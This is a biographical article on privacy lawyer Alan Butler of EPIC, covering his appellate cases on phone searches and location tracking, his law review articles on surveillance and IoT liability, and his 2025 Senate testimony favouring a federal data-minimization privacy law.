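# Alan Butler: from privacy litigator to executive director of EPIC

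## Legal training and appellate work at EPIC, 2011 to 2020

Alan Butler is an American privacy lawyer and the executive director and president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit research and advocacy group that has worked in Washington since 1994. EPIC campaigns for stronger privacy laws, asks federal agencies for records about surveillance, and takes part in court cases where an old legal rule is hard to apply to a new technology. Butler joined in 2011. He ran EPIC's litigation before becoming its executive director, according to *Alan Butler*, the biography on EPIC's website.

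Butler earned a degree in economics at Washington University in St. Louis and then studied law at UCLA. Just Security's *Alan Butler*, an early biography, lists him as chief technology editor of two student journals there, the UCLA Journal of Law and Technology and the Entertainment Law Review. EPIC (2013) gave his title as Appellate Advocacy Counsel in January 2013, and he still used it in June 2014. By January 2015 he was Senior Counsel, the title EPIC (2015) used when announcing a court appearance. He still held that title when he spoke at the American Bar Association's annual meeting in August 2018, an appearance recorded in Legal Talk Network's *Alan Butler*. He managed EPIC's amicus program under both titles.

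An amicus brief is a written argument that an outsider files in someone else's case. Judges are free to ignore it. But the parties to a criminal appeal are mostly fighting over one conviction, and an outsider can explain how a technology works or how a ruling would affect people who have no lawyer in the case. Amicus briefs suit a small organization like EPIC, whose archived staff page from about 2021 lists eleven people, including Butler. EPIC can file one without a client, a trial or an injury of its own, and a single brief may bear on a rule that binds every police force in the country.

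EPIC's other main tool in court is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency withholds them. A FOIA suit cannot make an agency change its practices, but it can force the release of records for use in briefs, testimony and news stories. In June 2020, EPIC settled a FOIA suit against Immigration and Customs Enforcement over warrantless phone searches. According to EPIC's archived case page, *Riley v. California*, the group obtained the agency's contracts with Cellebrite, a maker of phone-extraction devices, and documents showing that the devices could get past passcodes to reach email, photos and location history. One slide, on legal considerations, cited a Supreme Court case in which Butler had co-written EPIC's brief.

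### Riley v. California

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant, which is a judge's advance approval of a search. Under one old exception, officers may search a person they are arresting. In *Chimel v. California* (1969), the Supreme Court tied this power to two dangers, that the person might reach for a weapon or destroy evidence. Four years later, in *United States v. Robinson*, the Court let an officer open a cigarette pack from an arrested man's pocket without showing that either danger was present.

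Lower courts disagreed on whether police could search a phone without a warrant after an arrest, as they could a cigarette pack. Three federal appeals courts had allowed it, while another federal appeals court and the supreme courts of Florida and Ohio had not.

Police stopped David Riley in August 2009 for expired registration tags, found that his license was suspended, impounded the car and discovered two handguns under the hood. An officer took a smartphone from his pocket and looked through it. About two hours later, a detective who specialized in gangs searched it again and found photographs and videos that prosecutors used to connect Riley with a shooting a few weeks earlier. He was sentenced to 15 years to life. The Supreme Court heard his case alongside Brima Wurie's. Wurie's flip phone kept showing calls from "my house," so officers opened it, read the call log and traced the number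 to an apartment, where they found crack cocaine and a gun.

EPIC filed its brief in March 2014, signed by twenty-four technical experts and legal scholars. Butler wrote it with Marc Rotenberg, then EPIC's president. They described how much personal information a phone stores and how much more it can access, including through cameras and appliances in the owner's home. They also argued that police would lose little by waiting, since officers already had ways to secure the data while a judge decided whether there was probable cause.

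On June 25, 2014, the Court ruled unanimously that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. Justia's *In re Facebook Internet Tracking Litigation* (2014) reproduces the whole opinion because plaintiffs suing Facebook over web tracking filed it with their own judge the next day. Chief Justice John Roberts considered the two *Chimel* dangers, harm to officers and loss of evidence. He reasoned that data cannot hurt an officer, and that police worried about an accomplice wiping the phone remotely could switch it off or put it in a foil pouch that blocks radio signals. The federal government had argued that searching a phone's contents was no different in kind from searching a wallet, which Roberts compared to equating a ride on horseback with a flight to the moon. He weighed the government's weak interests against what a phone holds, including years of messages, thousands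 of photographs, browsing history and a record of the owner's movements.

He cited EPIC's brief twice. On page 20, he cited it for the statement that the average smartphone user has installed 33 apps, which together can reveal a great deal about the user's life. On page 21, he cited it for the point that users often do not know whether a file is stored on the phone or on a remote server. The second citation is more central to the argument, because the government had conceded that an arrest does not entitle police to search files stored remotely. If the owner cannot tell where a file is, neither can the officer, so a search of the phone may reach remote files that the exception does not cover.

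The two citations show that Roberts found EPIC's account of the technology reliable enough to use, but not that the brief decided the case, since his reasoning stands without them. EPIC's *Riley v. California*, the current version of its case page, lists ten amicus briefs on Riley's side, including EPIC's own. Roberts also drew on a brief from the Center for Democracy & Technology and its co-signers for the storage capacity of phones, and on one from criminal law professors for the foil pouches. Riley's own lawyers had already argued that a phone in police hands threatens nobody and that its evidence is safe. EPIC maintains that the Court also adopted other parts of its brief without mentioning it. That may be true, but there is no way to check because so many briefs made overlapping points.

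Rotenberg and Butler hoped the ruling would reach further. Their SCOTUSblog commentary the day after the decision, *In Riley v. California, a unanimous Supreme Court sets out Fourth Amendment for digital age*, predicted consequences for laptops, servers and the National Security Agency's (NSA) collection of phone records. They read the opinion as an attack on the third-party rule, which lets the government collect, without a warrant, records that a company holds about its customers. The opinion did not go that far. In a footnote, Roberts expressly set aside whether collecting or inspecting digital information in bulk counts as a search in other settings, and Rotenberg and Butler acknowledged that the issue had not come squarely before the Court. Butler later developed his reading of *Riley* in a law review article.

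By September 2014, EPIC had filed a brief with 33 experts and scholars in *Smith v. Obama*, a challenge to the phone records program, arguing that the *Riley* ruling supported a new rule for such records. It cited *Riley* again in 2018 on behalf of students whose teachers search their phones, and in 2020 on behalf of a lawyer whose phones officials had searched at an airport.

### The cases Butler argued

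Appellate courts do not normally let an amicus take part in oral argument. Butler's biographies list arguments before the supreme courts of New Jersey and New Mexico and the federal appeals courts for the Third Circuit and the D.C. Circuit, but do not name the cases. Court records and EPIC's announcements at the time identify at least one case for each court.

In New Jersey, EPIC took part in *State v. Earls*. Police investigating burglaries in January 2006 got T-Mobile to report a phone's location three times in real time, without a warrant, and followed the signal to a motel, where they arrested Thomas Earls. According to Midpage's *State v. Earls*, the trial judge thought Earls had a right to expect privacy in his location but excused the police because of an emergency, while the appeals court thought he had no such right. Grayson Barber, a Princeton attorney, spoke for EPIC at the first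 hearing in October 2012. EPIC argued then that tracking a phone is more invasive than attaching a GPS device to a car, which the US Supreme Court had restricted earlier that year (EPIC, 2012).

The New Jersey justices asked for more briefing and heard the case again on January 29, 2013. This time Butler argued as well; Chief Justice Rabner's opinion in *State v. Earls* (2013) lists him and Barber together as counsel, with Rotenberg on the briefs. EPIC used the second round to describe the current state of location tracking. That July the court held that police must get a warrant for cell-phone location data, as Technology Law Source's *New Jersey Supreme Court Holds Police Must Obtain Warrants for Cell Phone Tracking Data* (2013) reported. The justices remarked that EPIC had supplied "helpful details" about the technology, a phrase that EPIC's *State of New Jersey v Earls* repeats. The ruling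 is probably the clearest win on Butler's list, because the court adopted the warrant rule EPIC wanted.

*State v. Davis*, in New Mexico, was a qualified win for EPIC. In August 2006, state police and the National Guard flew helicopters over rural Taos County looking for marijuana. Norman Davis, ill in bed, heard noise, went outside and saw a helicopter about 50 feet overhead, throwing up dust. Officers on the ground told him what the crew had spotted. He agreed to a search, and they took 14 plants from his greenhouse. In its brief, summarized in EPIC (2014), EPIC relied on both property rights and the expectation of privacy around a home, and warned that drones would make aerial police surveillance far more common. Butler went to argue the case in January 2015. The opinion lists him with Rotenberg, Jeramie Scott of EPIC and Jerry Todd Wertheim, a lawyer in Santa Fe.

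The court threw out the evidence and reversed the conviction in October 2015. EPIC's *New Mexico Supreme Court Finds Warrantless Aerial Surveillance Violates Fourth Amendment* (2015) reported that the court had agreed with EPIC. The court did agree on the outcome, but only partly on the rule. EPIC had argued that surveillance from the airspace close to a home is a search. Justice Richard Bosson wrote instead that police may generally look down from the air without a warrant, but that this flight required one because of the noise, wind and debris. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, pointed out the same oddity, that the analysis depended on physical intrusion and had little to do with what the police learned.

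That is awkward for an organization worried about drones, since a small, quiet drone raises no dust. A lower court in the same case had gone further, finding that the state constitution protects people from targeted aerial surveillance, however quiet. Bosson declined to decide that question or to speculate about drones. Only Justice Edward Chávez, concurring separately, said that privacy at home should not depend on how noisy the government's surveillance is.

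Butler's Third Circuit case was *In re Nickelodeon*. Children who watched videos on Nick.com sued Viacom and Google, alleging that Viacom had passed their viewing records to Google for advertising. The Video Privacy Protection Act forbids companies to disclose what an identifiable person has watched. Viacom and Google replied that cookies and IP addresses, the numbers that mark a device on the internet, do not identify anyone. EPIC argued that Congress had made the Act's definition broad on purpose, so that it would still apply as technology changed. A reprint of the opinion, *Nickelodeon Consumer Privacy* (2021), lists Butler and Rotenberg together and marks Butler as having argued.

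In June 2016 the judges upheld the dismissal of most of the claims but revived one against Viacom, for intrusion on the children's privacy under New Jersey law, and sent it back to the trial court. WilmerHale's *Third Circuit Tackles New VPPA and Other Privacy Questions* (2016) called the result a partial victory for the defendants. EPIC's side lost on the federal statute, the issue EPIC had come to argue. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby that had filed on the other side, announced the ruling as a win in *Third Circuit blocks attempt to rewrite Video Privacy Protection Act* (2016).

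### Suing in EPIC's own name

In January 2018, Butler argued EPIC's own challenge to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before the D.C. Circuit, with Rotenberg on the briefs. The FAA had issued a rule for small commercial drones in 2016 and had declined to address privacy in it. EPIC argued that a 2012 statute required the agency to do so.

A party that sues in federal court must have standing, a concrete injury of its own that the court could put right. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Federal Aviation Administration*, Sentelle (2018), writing for three judges, found that EPIC lacked standing and dismissed the case without considering whether the agency had broken the law. EPIC had offered statements from two members of its advisory board, in Florida and in the Boston area, who feared that drones would watch them. But the statements relied heavily on tests of delivery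 drones, which the agency's drone rule largely did not cover. The judges considered the rest of the argument a chain of guesses: that the rule would bring more drones to those places, that the drones would carry cameras, that someone would record the footage, and that the recording would invade the two members' privacy.

EPIC also claimed an injury to its own work as an organization, and its loss on this claim looks avoidable. The court had reminded EPIC in advance to submit evidence, but EPIC offered no sworn statement on the point, only assertions in its brief and a reference to the "About" page of its website. Three years earlier, an animal rights group had won on a similar theory with declarations describing the information and money it had lost because of an agency's inaction. Similar declarations might not have saved EPIC's case, but they would have given the judges evidence to consider.

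The same court had also ruled against EPIC on standing six months earlier. In 2017 the group tried to stop a presidential commission on election integrity from collecting voter data before assessing the effect on privacy. Rotenberg argued the case, and Butler was on the brief. The trial judge thought EPIC had standing but refused an injunction. The appeals court upheld the refusal on the ground that EPIC lacked standing, as Justia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Presidential Advisory Commission on Election Integrity* (2017) recounts. Butler had by then written an article on how standing doctrine shields surveillance from review.

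EPIC's most ambitious lawsuit of the decade concerned the NSA's collection of phone records. In June 2013 the press published a secret order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves national security surveillance behind closed doors. The order required Verizon to give the NSA the records of all its customers' calls within the United States and between the United States and other countries. EPIC was a Verizon customer, so it could argue that the order covered its own records. A month later it petitioned the Supreme Court directly in *In re EPIC*, which Butler's early biography lists among his recent work.

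Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the government demand records "relevant" to an authorized investigation. EPIC argued that the word would limit nothing if it covered every phone record in the country. It asked for a writ of mandamus, a command from a higher court to a lower one that has exceeded its powers. According to EPIC's case page, the petitioner must have no other adequate way to get relief and a clear and indisputable right to the writ, and the writ must suit the circumstances. EPIC said it met the first condition because only the government and Verizon could appeal within the secret court system, and no ordinary court could overrule that system. Two scholars of the federal courts, James Pfander and Steven Vladeck, filed a brief agreeing that the Supreme Court had the power to act. Former Vice President Walter Mondale and the libertarian Cato Institute also supported the petition.

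On November 18, 2013, the Supreme Court denied EPIC's mandamus petition in a one-line order, *In re Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2013). Bateman (2013), in *Supreme Court Denies EPIC Mandamus Petition*, noted that the order came without a dissent or an explanation, so any account of why EPIC lost is an inference. *Supreme Court rejects plea to look at NSA program* (2013) reported that EPIC had bypassed the lower courts while other challenges were moving through them. That is the likeliest reason for the denial, because it made it hard for EPIC to insist that it had no other path. The order did not decide whether the NSA program was legal.

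Rotenberg is named in nearly all of these cases, usually alongside Butler. Rotenberg left EPIC in 2020, and Butler became interim head that April.

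## Law review articles and the communications law casebook

Most of EPIC's briefs carry Rotenberg's name as well as Butler's, so it is hard to tell which ideas were Butler's. But Butler was the sole author of four law review articles, which he wrote between 2013 and 2017 while he was still handling EPIC's appeals. In each, he takes a legal rule that predates networked computers and works out how it should apply to them.

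### Military code and the Third Amendment

Butler (2013) argued in *When Cyberweapons End Up on Private Networks* that the Third Amendment limits what the military may do to civilian computers. The amendment forbids the government to quarter soldiers in any house in peacetime without the owner's consent, and allows it in wartime only as the law prescribes. Courts have rarely had to apply it.

His main example was Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel developed to disrupt Iran's nuclear facilities. It spread to thousands of other systems worldwide, including Chevron's network. Butler thought spying tools and "hack-back" systems, which target an attacker's machines, could also end up on the computers of people uninvolved in the conflict.

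Butler had to read three of the amendment's words broadly to apply it to software. For "soldier," he pointed to English common law, which treated army horses as quartered, and to *Engblom v. Carey* (1982), in which a federal appeals court counted National Guardsmen as soldiers because the governor controlled them. He took military control to be the test, which military software would meet because the military controls it. For "quartered," he used old and new dictionaries that define the word as temporary lodging, and argued that files placed on a private system occupy it and can impose costs on its owner. He read "house" as any property from which the owner may exclude others, because the British quartering laws had also covered barns and outhouses.

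Smithblawg's *The Third Amendment and Cybersecurity* (2013), a post on a legal blog, disputed every step of Butler's argument. It noted that the old case about horses refers to them as horses, and that *Engblom* was about human beings. The legal scholar Steven Friedland also lists horses among the burdens that English kings imposed on private homes, but this supports Butler only on the meaning of "quartered." The objection about "house" is the hardest to answer, because the Fourth Amendment protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects," which suggests that the drafters would have written a longer list if they had wanted one. The blogger's point that nobody notices a worm like Stuxnet is weaker, because an unnoticed trespasser is still trespassing.

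Butler's policy proposal does not depend on his constitutional argument, which treats malware as a soldier. He wanted Congress, not the president alone, to authorize operations that could affect civilian networks. He also wanted security standards developed jointly with industry and a public system of accountability. The constitutional theory has gained little acceptance. *Third Amendment and Mass Surveillance* (2014) cites Butler's article but leaves malware such as Stuxnet out of its own argument. In *Coming Soon?* (2025), Healey and Rosenzweig judged that a president who ordered military cyber operations on American networks would face few legal or procedural obstacles.

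### Secret surveillance and standing

Butler's next article was about standing, the rule on which EPIC later lost its drone case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, lawyers and human rights groups challenged a 2008 amendment to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) that authorized surveillance of foreigners' communications. They feared that the government would pick up their international calls and emails, and this fear had hurt them financially and professionally. In February 2013, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing, according to SCOTUSblog's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*.

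Above the Law's *The Hidden Blessings of the NSA's Spying* (2013) explained that this left the plaintiffs unable to prove that anyone was watching them unless the government admitted it, which the government had no need to do until it chose to use what it had collected. The majority replied that a communications company ordered to assist could bring a challenge, as could a criminal defendant if prosecutors disclosed the surveillance. But according to *The Government Admits 9 Defendants Spied On Under Section 702 Have Not Gotten FISA Notice*, on the blog emptywheel, no defendant received such a notice until 2013, although the statute required it. Five notices had followed by April 2014, and then none came for 20 months.

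Butler and Rotenberg had pressed for more disclosure before the ruling. In a brief for the challengers, EPIC (2012) pointed out that the law requires public reports on how many people ordinary wiretaps affect, but required none for the 2008 program. They argued that without such figures, it was reasonable to fear interception. Butler returned to the subject in *Standing Up to Clapper: How to Increase Transparency and Oversight of FISA Surveillance*.

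Remedies based on public reporting are limited because totals do not identify anyone. A report that the government intercepted the communications of 90,000 people would help Congress decide whether to keep the program, but it would not help any one of them prove to a judge that she was among them. Leaks did more for plaintiffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Surveillance and the Future of Standing to Sue Post-Clapper* noted that people filed new lawsuits after the press revealed the phone records program. The government still disputed standing. In *Smith v. Obama*, it pointed out that the plaintiff was a Verizon Wireless customer, while the leaked order was addressed to a different Verizon subsidiary.

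### How far Riley reaches

That detail comes from *Get a Warrant* (Butler, 2015), an article on the consequences of *Riley v. California*. Butler read the decision as a method that courts could reuse. The justices had declined to extend a rule made for cigarette packs to smartphones, because a phone holds far more information, much of it more revealing. He asked which other old rules would fail the same test.

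Butler thought *Riley* applied easily to laptops and other computers seized during an arrest, since the Court had described phones as small computers. *United States v. Correa* was harder. Federal drug agents took four garage door openers from a man's car and drove around the neighborhood pressing the buttons until a door opened, which led them to his apartment building. The trial judge saw no violation. Butler noted that the Court in *Riley* had compared searching remote files through a phone to using a key from a suspect's pocket to search his house, which is close to what the agents had done.

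About a third of the article concerns the NSA's phone records and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the precedent the government relied on. In that case, the phone company attached a pen register to a robbery suspect's line at the police's request. Butler explained that the device counted electrical pulses and printed the digits dialed, but could not tell whether anyone answered. The Supreme Court held that using the device was not a search, partly because callers knowingly give the numbers they dial to the phone company.

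The NSA's records included how long each call lasted, which device made it, and routing data that could place a cell phone within about a square kilometer. One expert estimated that the program could generate 140 gigabytes a day, or about 70 million pages. Butler concluded that *Smith* does not fit such records, just as the cigarette-pack rule does not fit a phone.

Whether he was right depends on why the Court ruled as it did in *Smith*. If it was because a pen register reveals so little, richer records call for a new rule, but if it was because the caller had given the information to a company, the amount doesn't matter. *Riley* could not settle this, because the phone was Riley's own and the justices had expressly declined to address bulk collection. Butler was also writing as an advocate, since EPIC's brief in *Smith v. Obama* made the same argument.

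Congress ended the bulk program in 2015, before the Supreme Court ruled on it. Butler was largely right about location records, which he had named as another likely extension. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's past locations, even though the phone company held the records. Goldfoot describes the majority as giving defendants some legal control over the phone network's own computers.

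Some lower courts were already reading *Riley* more narrowly. A federal judge in Maryland held that border agents need only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than a warrant requires, to search a device forensically. In Michigan, police searching a home for drugs under a warrant switched on a digital camera and found what an officer believed was child pornography. The judge upheld the search, reasoning that a camera holds much less information than a phone.

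Butler tried to reconcile these rulings. He suggested that forensic examination of a device would need its own legal justification, but that officers already conducting a lawful search could use what they came across in a first look. The compromise is sensible, but it does not fit easily with *Riley*, where a detective went through the phone without forensic tools.

### Who pays for a hacked camera

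In *Products Liability and the Internet of (Insecure) Things*, Butler (2017) asked whether the makers of hacked consumer devices should pay the victims of attacks that use them. On September 20, 2016, attackers had flooded the security blog KrebsOnSecurity with traffic from more than a million such devices, mainly routers, cameras and video recorders. A month later, a similar attack on the internet company Dyn disrupted access across the East Coast.

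His case rests on who can prevent the harm. Suing hackers does little good, since they are hard to deter and often have no money. The owner of a hacked camera may never notice the hack, because the camera still works. The manufacturer can often secure its devices remotely, but it has little reason to spend money on that while the harm falls on strangers.

In a hypothetical case, a company sells 100,000 security cameras, all with the same factory password. A hacker logs in to them, adds them to a network of other makers' devices and knocks an online shop offline for a day. The shop replaces a damaged server and loses a day of sales. It has no contract with the camera company but can still sue, because courts almost unanimously let foreseeable bystanders recover for harm from defective products.

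The shop must first show a defect. Butler expected most of these claims to be about design, and preferred the risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided a foreseeable harm. Lawyers often write the underlying comparison as B < PL, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a unique password costs ten cents per camera, so B is $10,000. If an attack like this has a one-in-ten chance of happening and would cause a $500,000 loss, PL is $50,000, and the company should have paid for the passwords.

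Some courts ask instead whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The shop would do worse under that test, because people who buy cameras seldom have any expectations about the software.

A shared password is an easy example because it is cheap to fix. Many flaws are coding errors that are hard to find. Butler suggested treating some of them as manufacturing defects, like an exploding soda bottle, for which a company is liable however careful it was. He admitted that the fit was imperfect, and it is probably worse than that, because a manufacturing defect normally affects only an occasional unit, while a coding error is usually in every copy.

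The company's next defense is that a criminal did the damage. A crime by someone else can break the chain of causation, but generally not if it was a foreseeable result of the defect. Butler's best analogy is *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers raced to catch him and caused a crash, and the station was liable along with them. By 2016, device makers had even clearer warning than the station had, after years of public reports about insecure devices and attacks that used them.

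Butler says much less about the more basic question of whether this company's cameras made any difference. If the hacker controlled a million devices, the company can argue that the shop would have gone down even without its 100,000. Courts can divide responsibility among several wrongdoers, but the shop would first have to find out whose devices were used in the attack. This seems a more serious obstacle than foreseeability.

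The last obstacle is the economic loss rule, which limits recovery for financial harm that does not come from injury to a person or damage to property. Butler relied on a draft from the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges whose legal summaries courts often follow. Under the draft, even fairly minor property damage can allow recovery of related financial losses. The shop can therefore seek the cost of replacing its broken server and perhaps some of the lost sales. If the server had not been damaged, the lost sales would probably be unrecoverable.

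Butler argued that most victims could clear this hurdle, because attacks also damage software and data. But the draft he cited limits property damage to tangible property. He also cited a survey in which more than half the companies had to replace "hardware or software" after an attack, but that figure does not show how many lost a physical machine. Many denial-of-service attacks only overwhelm a server, which works again once the traffic stops. The claim is much easier to make when a hacked device directly causes physical damage. *The Intersection of Product Liability Law and the Internet of Things* (Amodio, 2021) gives the example of a networked sprinkler system that a hacker could use to flood a basement.

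Butler's most original proposal was a duty to patch. Courts have traditionally judged a product as it was on the day of sale, though more than half the states also require sellers to warn of some dangers discovered later. A warning does little here, because the camera's owner, who would receive it, has little reason to act on it, and the shop has no connection with the camera company. Butler therefore wanted manufacturers to be liable if they failed to fix serious flaws that they knew or should have known about.

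He would make the duty depend partly on how much contact and control a company keeps after the sale. That is fair to a company that can't update its devices, but it creates a perverse incentive, because a firm that builds an update system takes on a duty that a maker of cheap, unpatchable cameras might escape. That maker could still be liable for its original design, but a court would have to treat the lack of an update system as a defect in itself.

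Courts have not taken up Butler's invitation. Fichtner and Strader, in *Will Liability Litigation Help Protect from Cyber-Physical Attacks?*, looked for American decisions holding a manufacturer liable for inadequate device security and found none. They doubted that lawsuits would soon bring much change. California instead passed a statute in 2018 requiring reasonable security features in connected devices. Butler's point about control after the sale has held up better than his hopes for litigation. Peck (2022), in *Products Liability Revolution*, likewise argued that updates and constant monitoring unsettle the old rules, because the maker never fully gives up control of a connected product.

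### The casebook

Butler also co-wrote the law school textbook *Communications Law and Policy: Cases and Materials* with Jerry Kang, a law professor at UCLA, where Butler studied. Communications law developed industry by industry, with separate rules for telephone, broadcast and cable companies, but Kang and Butler organize the book by concept, including power, entry, pricing and access. A student learning about entry, for example, compares how the law decides who may offer a service in each industry. This structure has held up well as the industries have merged, since one company may now sell phone service, television and internet access over the same wire.

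Butler was already a co-author when Blake Reid joined for Edition 7.5. Reid wrote in *Communications Law and Policy Casebook* that he had always taught telecommunications law from the book. The new edition is free under a Creative Commons license that lets anyone copy and share it with credit, but not sell it or distribute altered versions. A notice in *Communications Law and Policy* attributes the book's opinions to the authors and not their employers, so the book should not be read as stating EPIC's positions.

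Butler's biographies at EPIC and Just Security list no law school teaching post. His contribution to legal education has been the casebook, which others teach from.

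## Becoming executive director and the case for a federal privacy law, 2020 to 2025

On April 21, 2020, EPIC's board announced that Marc Rotenberg was leaving and that Butler would run the organization while the board searched for a permanent successor. In *Statement from Anita Allen, Chair of the Board of EPIC*, Allen (2020) praised Rotenberg's work and expressed confidence in Butler. She wrote that it was time for new leadership but did not explain why.

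Five days earlier, the technology news site Protocol had published a story about a dispute inside EPIC, which the Benton Institute's *Employees say Marc Rotenberg put their health at risk* summarizes. Protocol reported that in March Rotenberg kept working alongside his staff for two days without telling them he had taken a coronavirus test, which came back positive. Some employees said he had put them at risk and weakened EPIC's case against invasive coronavirus surveillance. Protocol also reported that several people had resigned and others had asked the board to change how EPIC was managed.

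Rotenberg disputes much of this account. In April 2021 he sued Protocol and Politico, which had the same parent company. His complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Libel Portion of the Rotenberg v. Politico Lawsuit*, said that he had followed all the medical advice he received, that he had never written that he should have quarantined, and that nobody had resigned because of his conduct. He attributed his departure to Protocol's article, not to his actions in March. According to the post, the two are hard to separate because the article was about those actions. A federal judge later dismissed the suit without deciding whether the story was accurate. She lacked jurisdiction because Rotenberg and some of the publishers' indirect owners were citizens of Washington, D.C., according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Rotenberg v. Politico LLC Dismissed on Jurisdictional Grounds*.

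EPIC's funding was uncertain when Butler took over. Rotenberg said he had told employees that EPIC had funding for at least six months but would probably have to cancel its annual fundraising dinner.

Butler became EPIC's permanent executive director around the start of 2021. EPIC describes him as interim director during 2020, and Butler (2025) wrote in a biography for the Senate that he had been executive director since 2021. The board chose him after a six-month international search, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) interviewed him soon afterward. The interview mentions Virginia's privacy law, passed in 2021, as recent news.

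### Colleagues, board and partners

Butler's two deputy directors, according to EPIC, are John Davisson, who also directs enforcement, and Caitriona Fitzgerald, who also directs policy. Four senior lawyers run the main programs: Sara Geoghegan on consumer privacy, Megan Iorio on platform governance, Calli Schroeder on AI and human rights, and Jeramie Scott on surveillance oversight. Scott worked with Butler on the New Mexico helicopter case.

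EPIC's executive director automatically holds the office of president on its board. By January 2023 the board's chair was Shoshana Zuboff, author of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, as EPIC (2023) announced. Butler used the phrase "surveillance capitalism" twice in his 2025 Senate testimony. Three more directors joined in January 2026, according to EPIC (2026). One of them, the civil rights lawyer David Brody, had begun his career as an EPIC fellow reporting to Butler.

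EPIC often works with other groups. It wrote *The State of Privacy* (2025), a scorecard of state privacy laws, with U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy organization. Public News Service (2024) names R.J. Cross of PIRG as a co-author of the previous year's edition. Speaking for EPIC in its *States get failing grades for privacy laws, but tide may be turning* (2025), Fitzgerald argued that many of the laws protect privacy in name only.

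In the same month, EPIC and Enforce, a unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Google's real-time bidding system. When someone opens a web page, the system auctions the ad space and sends data about the visitor to potential bidders. EPIC and ICCL Enforce's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, Penalties, and Other Relief* (2025) alleged that Google's system did not comply with a new law that restricts sending Americans' data to foreign adversaries. In EPIC's *Google and CEO Sundar Pichai under fire for sending Americans' data*, Geoghegan made the case for EPIC, and Enforce's director, Johnny Ryan, accused Google of having known about the security flaw for at least a decade. Butler cited the complaint in his Senate testimony, but its claims remain allegations.

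### From the 2021 interview to the 2025 hearing

In the IAPP interview, Butler named two main aims: a comprehensive federal privacy law and a new data protection agency to enforce it. He thought Congress would take up privacy again that session because both parties were interested, and that it might make progress if more divisive issues stalled. He also expected state laws to build demand for a federal one. Congress considered two broad bills, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act in 2022 and the American Privacy Rights Act in 2024, but passed neither.

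On July 30, 2025, Butler testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee as one of five witnesses. He still mainly wanted a federal law that let states pass stronger protections, but he had become more flexible about who would enforce it. In *Statement of Alan Butler*, Butler (2025) called for either the FTC or a new agency to enforce the law, provided the enforcer had enough resources. This was a concession, since a privacy bill is easier to pass if it does not also create an agency.

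Butler had also seen four more years of what states did without Congress. In 2021 he had described the states as a source of pressure for a national law, but by 2025 he was citing most of their laws as a warning.

By Butler's count, 19 states had passed general privacy laws since 2018, starting with California. In 2019 Washington State considered a bill that technology companies lobbied heavily to weaken. It failed there, but Virginia used it as a model in 2021, and Butler counted 16 more states that largely followed Virginia. The remaining state, Maryland, passed a stricter law in 2024. Other witnesses counted 20 states, probably because they included Florida, whose law covers so few companies that some lists leave it out.

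The scorecard that EPIC wrote with PIRG gave eight of the 19 laws an F and none an A. The grades are useful for comparing the laws, but they are not independent evidence that Butler's standard is right, because EPIC helped choose the criteria. The texts of the Virginia and Maryland laws support his argument better.

### Why notice and choice fails

Virginia's law limits companies to collecting and using data for the purposes they disclose, so a company can widen its own limits by adding purposes to its privacy policy. This led Butler to call the law a "legal license to steal our data." The law requires consent for sensitive data, but it defines the term narrowly and exempts data filed under a digital identifier instead of a name, although companies use these identifiers to track people. Virginians can ask a company to delete their data, but they must approach hundreds or thousands of companies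 one at a time, and they cannot know which data brokers hold it. The law also does not allow them to sue.

Lawyers call this model notice and choice. The company gives notice of what it does with data, and anyone who keeps using the service counts as having agreed. Butler thinks notice fails because it does not stop any practice and rewards companies for describing their purposes as broadly as possible. He thinks choice fails because it depends on people reading and understanding the policies and realistically being able to refuse, even though they need many of the services for work, school or medical care.

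Samuel Levine, who had led the FTC's consumer protection bureau until that January, testified to the subcommittee about enforcement. His office had acted against companies that shared people's medication records with Facebook or let employees spy through home security cameras. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Protecting the Virtual You* (2026), he said that in every case the company's lawyers argued the practice was legal because its privacy policy disclosed it. The FTC still won or settled such cases, but it had to rely on a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Levine wanted clear rules about what companies may collect.

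### How data minimization would work

Butler's alternative is data minimization. A company could collect and use only the data reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide what a person asked for, and would have to delete the data once it no longer needed them for that purpose.

His example was a map app. Someone who asks for directions expects the app to use her location to find a route, but she does not expect the company to pass it to other firms that combine it with other records and build a profile of her. Notice and choice allows the company to do this if its privacy policy discloses it, while data minimization prohibits it even then, because the app can give directions without sharing her location with those firms.

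Butler wanted to limit companies to the data needed for the product or service the user requested. Virginia's law also limits data to what a purpose requires, but it lets the company choose the purpose. Maryland's law, which was due to take effect that October, comes closer to what he wanted, with strong data minimization rules and a ban on selling sensitive data.

Butler pointed out that Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires minimization, so many companies must be following such a rule. But the passage he quoted limits data to what is necessary for "the purposes for which they are processed," which is closer to Virginia's wording than to his own. The GDPR is still stricter than Virginia's law because it restricts those purposes in other ways, but a company that complies with it might have to change a good deal to meet Butler's standard.

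Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, objected that a minimization rule has to let products improve, because people expect their technology to be better every year. Suppose the map app keeps records of old trips to predict traffic. It could give directions without those records, but the directions would be worse. Butler's phrase "reasonably necessary" could be read to allow this use, but does not clearly do so. A statute would have to either list such uses or leave them to regulators and judges, and companies would push for leniency either way.

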